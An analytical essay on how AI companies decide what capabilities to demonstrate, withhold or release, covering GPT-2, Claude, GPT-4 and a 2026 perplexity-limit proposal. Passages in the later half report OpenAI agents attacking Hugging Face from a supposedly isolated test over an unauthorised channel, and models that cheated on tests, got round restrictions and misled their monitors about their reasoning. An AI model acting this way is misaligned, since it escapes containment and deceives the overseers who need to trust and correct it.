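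OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2 in May 2019, the third in August and the full model in November. Other groups had built larger language models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field one complete staged release to learn from.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months OpenAI staff watched online communities with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and attributed these discussions to the media attention that followed the announcement. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no direct misuse on public forums.

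If it was right about the cause, this was a small natural test of the misuse claim, in which publicity led to talk but not to visible attempts at misuse, even though anyone could download a weaker version of the model. However, GPT-2 took some programming skill to use, and Solaiman and colleagues expected simpler tools to let unskilled people misuse language models, just as an app had already let them make deepfakes. They also acknowledged that they couldn't see what governments and organised criminals were doing.

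OpenAI had helped to create the media attention by briefing selected journalists under embargo. Many headlines then described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. The Next Web criticised OpenAI for mixing news about one model with a general discussion of the ethics of releasing models, and one researcher complained that journalists had got an early look while academics had not. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they hadn't known the model to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe.

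OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but attention was useful to it in other ways. Its explanation of the release strategy ended by inviting people to apply for jobs, and a month later it set up a company that could take money from investors. The warning could still have been sincere. OpenAI also negotiated agreements with four research institutions so that they could study how to detect GPT-2's writing, how biased the model was and how extremists might use it.

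A staged release works only if the developer can protect what it has not yet released. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes a failure in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI at first offered Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

The race claim had a clearer influence on Anthropic. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. In a March 2023 statement, Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It also said it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities "even without publication", which treats a demonstration as risky even when no technical details come with it.

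Anthropic also said it had changed course and begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By this reasoning, other companies would have learned something new from a chatbot as good as Claude in summer 2022, but much less after ChatGPT.

Anthropic probably lost a lot of business by holding Claude back, since OpenAI got the first million users, and it gained little publicity in return. That makes its stated reason more believable than if it had announced a dangerous model and then refused to release it. Anthropic may also have had practical reasons, since it was about a year old and might have struggled to run a popular public service.

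People later disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models, including GPT-4, on most common tests. Some people who follow AI safety accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and a few recalled its leaders saying something like that in private. But the 2023 statement contains no such commitment. It says only that Anthropic aims to be thoughtful, and it's hard to prove that a company failed to do that.

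If Anthropic had promised to show a capability only after someone else had shown something close to it, the rule would have been easier to check. Claude 3 Opus would have been a marginal case, because it was only slightly ahead of GPT-4. Mythos would have broken the rule, because it came well ahead of the trend.

In the 2023 statement, Anthropic also argued for disclosing evidence of danger. It wrote that compelling evidence will be essential if large models turn out to be very dangerous, and that it sees its job as sounding the alarm if making AI safe proves practically impossible. The policies of withholding and disclosing conflict when an ability is both impressive and frightening, as Mythos's hacking was. Anthropic could have used the two policies to justify either announcing that ability or staying silent about it.

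### What OpenAI asked its forecasters

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a week after Anthropic's statement. Before the launch, it tried to predict how the release would affect the race between developers. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, the company recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to GPT-4's timing, publicity and method of sale would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk.

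The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter communications strategy than the one for GPT-3. OpenAI cautioned, based on recent launches, that keeping quiet can have a limited effect, particularly when a capability is new and easy to use. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had presented as a modest research preview, though GPT-3 is another example.

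These forecasts support the race claim less strongly than they first appear to. OpenAI published only their direction, so a further six months of delay might have cut the risk by 1% or by half. It also didn't name the indicators, so outsiders can't compare the predictions with what happened. OpenAI reports nothing about whether showing GPT-4 without releasing it would have been riskier than releasing it with little publicity, which is the comparison that matters most for the slogan.

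OpenAI didn't say why it decided against the extra delay, but it said acceleration risk was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work. Another edition of the same passage gives eight months, though only about seven passed between the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022 and its launch. OpenAI would have wanted to do much of that testing and retraining before selling the model anyway, so the fear of a race may have delayed the launch by months or hardly at all.

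It also studied the effects abroad and concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. This demand can start a race even if no laboratory learns anything new. If customers see an American chatbot and ask for one that works better in their own language, a local company has a reason to build it.

OpenAI publicly demonstrated GPT-4's ability to interpret images about six months before giving most customers access to it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes examples of the model reading a chart, answering an exam question in French about a diagram, and explaining what was odd about a photograph of a man ironing on a moving taxi. Competitors could see these results throughout the delay. The report did not reveal the model's size or how OpenAI had trained it, citing both competition and safety.

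OpenAI was more careful when it showed dangerous abilities. One tester connected GPT-4 to software for chemistry research and online purchasing, and used it to find a purchasable substitute for a known drug. OpenAI published an example that started from a harmless leukaemia drug, and warned that the same approach could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. This reduced the data hazard, because readers didn't get a list of dangerous chemicals, but it didn't remove the idea hazard.

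### The case for showing early

OpenAI usually defends releasing models as iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from how people use each one. It made a version of this argument about GPT-2, saying that staged release gave the public time to get used to needing to trust written text less. The GPT-4 system card lists learning from deployment among the things OpenAI was balancing against risk.

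The argument also suits a company that needs customers. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said that OpenAI had deployed its technology partly to help sustain the business and partly to get practice at having an effect on the real world. He thought that the company now had to see people using its models at work in order to develop them further. Those are honest reasons, but learning how to improve a product is different from giving society time to prepare for it.

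Ilya Sutskever came to a similar view with less obvious commercial motives. He co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built an AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance. He thought people have to see very powerful AI because even most AI researchers can't really imagine it. He also predicted that once AI feels powerful, competing companies will start to cooperate on safety, and governments and the public will want to act.

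Sutskever expects a frightening demonstration to make rivals more careful, which is nearly the opposite of the race claim. Events in 2026 partly support both views. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September, after a summer of alarming incidents. But their companies have so far kept releasing models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all brought out new ones within a short time of each other in November, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter.

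People can also learn about AI from demonstrations of existing systems. CivAI, an American non-profit organisation, builds interactive demonstrations, such as one that writes a convincing scam email for a particular target, and shows them to officials. A competing laboratory learns nothing from this, and most of the people watching have no interest in fraud. Shevlane and colleagues recommended this sort of educational demonstration in 2023, and suggested presenting formal test results alongside the video or interactive demo so that officials could see it was based on serious evidence.

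A demonstration that uses public models can't warn anyone about models that a company keeps to itself. These internal models have become a larger part of the argument for demonstrating capabilities. If a company uses its best model only internally, voters can't ask for rules about it and outside researchers can't look for faults, but the model can still do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a supposedly isolated test. About 1,200 agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 joined the attack.

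Still, telling people about a model doesn't require releasing it. Most of this argument supports publishing test results and incident reports, or giving outside testers access. It supports a public launch only if people won't believe or understand those reports until they have tried the system. Sutskever may be right that this is often true. The response to ChatGPT is some evidence, since developers had access to similar models for months before most people took notice.

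### Results from models nobody can buy

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. The following month, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and an unreleased research version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

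A mathematical proof is an unusually convincing demonstration because outsiders can check it without having the model. It doesn't reveal how many attempts failed or how much a human mathematician helped, but it would probably do more to persuade a doubtful laboratory that the approach works than a launch video, for which the company can choose the best clips. A proof is also no use to a criminal, so publishing one raises almost no concern except that demonstrations speed up the race between laboratories.

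Google soon published proofs as well. It may have been responding to Anthropic, or it may already have had results ready, since it had been working on AI for mathematics for years. The timing also suited Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public that November, around the same week as the Riemann proof. Proving a famous theorem is good publicity for a company seeking investors, whatever other reasons Anthropic had for announcing it.

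Companies publicised these results while having trouble with the models that produced them. On 24 November Axios published a report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some employees were asking whether the companies should keep future models internal, and whether they should train new ones at all. Sources said training had taught advanced models to cheat on tests and get round restrictions. Some models also gave misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

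OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also had little to do with rivals or criminals. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI gave up the release because the model had done worse in safety tests. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to hide what the model could do, and by November it was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

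An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases even if doing so lost the company money. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says that Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also describes a compromise under consideration, in which companies would offer advanced models to businesses and scientists for particular uses instead of giving the public access to the models' full capabilities.

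The Axios report is second-hand evidence from unnamed sources, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. It still shows how hard it is to keep a powerful model secret. More than two dozen people discussed systems that neither company had released, and the public learned that these were far more capable than the models on sale. The article would have encouraged a competitor that had doubted whether better models were possible.

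Officials reacted too. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted Congress to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act. These were same-day reactions to an article, not legislation, but both politicians were responding to information the companies hadn't given them.

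Disclosing an incident reveals a capability as well as a failure. When OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it warned defenders and gave officials something definite to investigate, but it also told everyone that AI agents could break into a real company and coordinate in large numbers. OpenAI had little choice by then, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack. A company would have more freedom to stay silent about an incident with no outside victim, and outsiders cannot know how many of those there have been.

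### Pachocki's graph

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that includes a graph of how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of data. AI companies usually keep this information secret, but Pachocki wanted laboratories to compare their progress on this measure and agree on limits.

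The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads text it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one, so lower scores are better. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means it typically assigned the correct one a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or about 40%, and the model that began to produce important mathematical results scored 0.76, or about 47%.

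Small improvements on this scale can come with large changes in a model's abilities, and Pachocki admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises at 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they can monitor their models better, for instance by finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

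OpenAI considered the race claim but still published its internal pretraining metrics. Pachocki wrote that publishing the numbers gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, frontier laboratories normally treat such figures as trade secrets.

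OpenAI's graph may have shown competitors what to invest in, as well as where OpenAI stood. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It then shows a huge improvement by GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and a model OpenAI hadn't released. Anyone deciding where to spend money could conclude that pretraining was producing large gains again. Pachocki attributed most of the recent acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing.

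The harm may have been small. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so another company can't run the same test and see how far behind it is. If Christiano is right that the leading laboratories learn little from published results, they probably already knew that pretraining was improving. Pachocki also didn't explain how OpenAI had achieved the lower scores.

The private test is a bigger problem for Pachocki's proposal. Laboratories train on different data and split text into pieces differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's head of AI made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.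 Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories are difficult to compare and that the measure omits later training. He did not set a first limit or a date.

If nobody agrees to a limit, OpenAI will have given its competitors information without making anything safer. The disclosure makes more sense as an opening offer. Rivals who suspect each other of racing ahead can't negotiate a slower pace until one of them reveals something, and OpenAI had to risk accelerating AI development to find out whether the others would follow.

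### Why companies publicise results and guard methods

If demonstrations help rivals more than technical details do, a company that feared a race would say less about its results than about its methods. Most companies say more about their results. OpenAI published GPT-4's exam scores but not its training method. It showed how o1's accuracy rose with more computation but hid most of the model's reasoning. In 2026 companies announced theorems proved by models that nobody outside those companies could use.

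The practice of showing results while withholding methods is at most weak evidence against the claim. AI companies know more than anyone about what helps their competitors, and they evidently think their methods are worth protecting. But publicity about results also attracts customers, investors and job applicants, and publishing a method brings in much less. A company might therefore show its results even if it knew that this would help rivals more than publishing the method would.

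Suppose a demonstration would bring an AI company $500 million in new business but cost it $200 million by making a competitor move sooner. Publishing the method would bring in $10 million and cost $100 million. The company will show the result and hide the method, although the demonstration helps the competitor twice as much. Neither calculation includes any harm to the public from a faster race, because the company doesn't pay for it.

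A company's stated reasons are therefore most informative when they go against its commercial interest. Anthropic acted against its commercial interest when it kept Claude from the public in 2022, and so did OpenAI when it published Pachocki's graph, at least in the short run. Saying that a method is too dangerous to publish is less informative, since a company that cared only about money would also keep the method secret.

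### Comparing the options

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues gave advice that was mainly about testing for dangerous abilities but is also useful for deciding what to show and withhold. They recommended demonstrations for officials, and caution about sharing details that would help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. Those details include clever ways of getting a model to do something and the data researchers use to test it, since another group could train its own model on that data.

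Shevlane and colleagues also worried about what developers tell each other. If a company shares its test results before a launch, competitors may learn that a better product is coming and rush to release their own, or discover that they are falling behind and cut back on safety. They suggested that developers promptly report serious problems with a model's behaviour, but describe its training only in general terms. For dangerous abilities, a developer would report only that its model had passed some high threshold, and share the rest when it released the model.

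Under this policy, developers would promptly share problems like the concealed reasoning reported by Axios. This information would help another laboratory check its own models but would help very little in building a stronger one. Reporting a threshold is a weaker protection because, although it hides small differences between companies, the first company to report still reveals that it is ahead.

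The main choices have different effects on each group:

| Option | Rivals | Would-be misusers | Defenders | Officials and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Learn nothing unless someone leaks it | Learn nothing | Get no warning | Can't prepare or object |
| Private briefing | Learn little if everyone keeps the secret | Learn little | Can start work before the news is out | Officials can act, but the public can't judge |
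| Delayed or partial results | Learn later, or in less detail | May get an idea but no tool | Know roughly what to expect | Can debate it using facts the company chose |
| Restricted access | See what customers publish and may get to copy outputs | Have to get past checks and monitoring | Can use the model to fix weaknesses | Can have experts test the company's claims |
| Full release | Can study the model and learn from its outputs | Can use it, with few limits if the weights are open | Can use it too, but get no head start | See for themselves, perhaps too late |

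Silence prevents a race better than the other options, but only until the secret gets out. Anthropic kept quiet about Claude for less than a year, when the company was small and few people were paying attention. By 2026 thousands of people worked at the leading laboratories, and journalists were looking for sources among them. Silence also requires the most trust in the company, because nobody else knows there is anything to check.

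Officials and defenders rarely need publicity, so a private briefing can still inform them. Its main weakness is that the company chooses what to tell them. An official who has seen only a company's slides can't easily tell a real danger from a sales pitch. It would help if government testers could use the model themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos.

Delaying the release of results is useful if people use the time to study the risks. During the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full, researchers worked on detecting machine-written text and recorded how people talked about misuse. A partial announcement can backfire, though. The mystery around GPT-2 attracted Connor Leahy, a student who tried to replicate the model.

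Restricted access is the best option for defenders who need the model itself, as those fixing software flaws with Mythos did. It does little to prevent publicity, since customers like to show what they have made, and it can fail completely if the weights leak.

What a laboratory should show, withhold or release depends on whether potential misusers lack the idea or the means. For example, a company might find a way to use AI to fake photographs of car damage that insurers accept as real. If anyone could do this with public image software, announcing the trick would give fraudsters all they need. The company should tell insurers privately and say nothing in public until they have changed their checks.

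If only the company's own unreleased model can make such pictures, an announcement gives fraudsters nothing to use yet. The main drawback is that other laboratories learn what is possible. The company can let insurers test their checks against the model in the meantime, but it can't wait indefinitely. If the insurers need three months to prepare and a competitor will probably release a similar model in two, the company should warn all the insurers straight away, even though some would probably talk and the competitor might hear.
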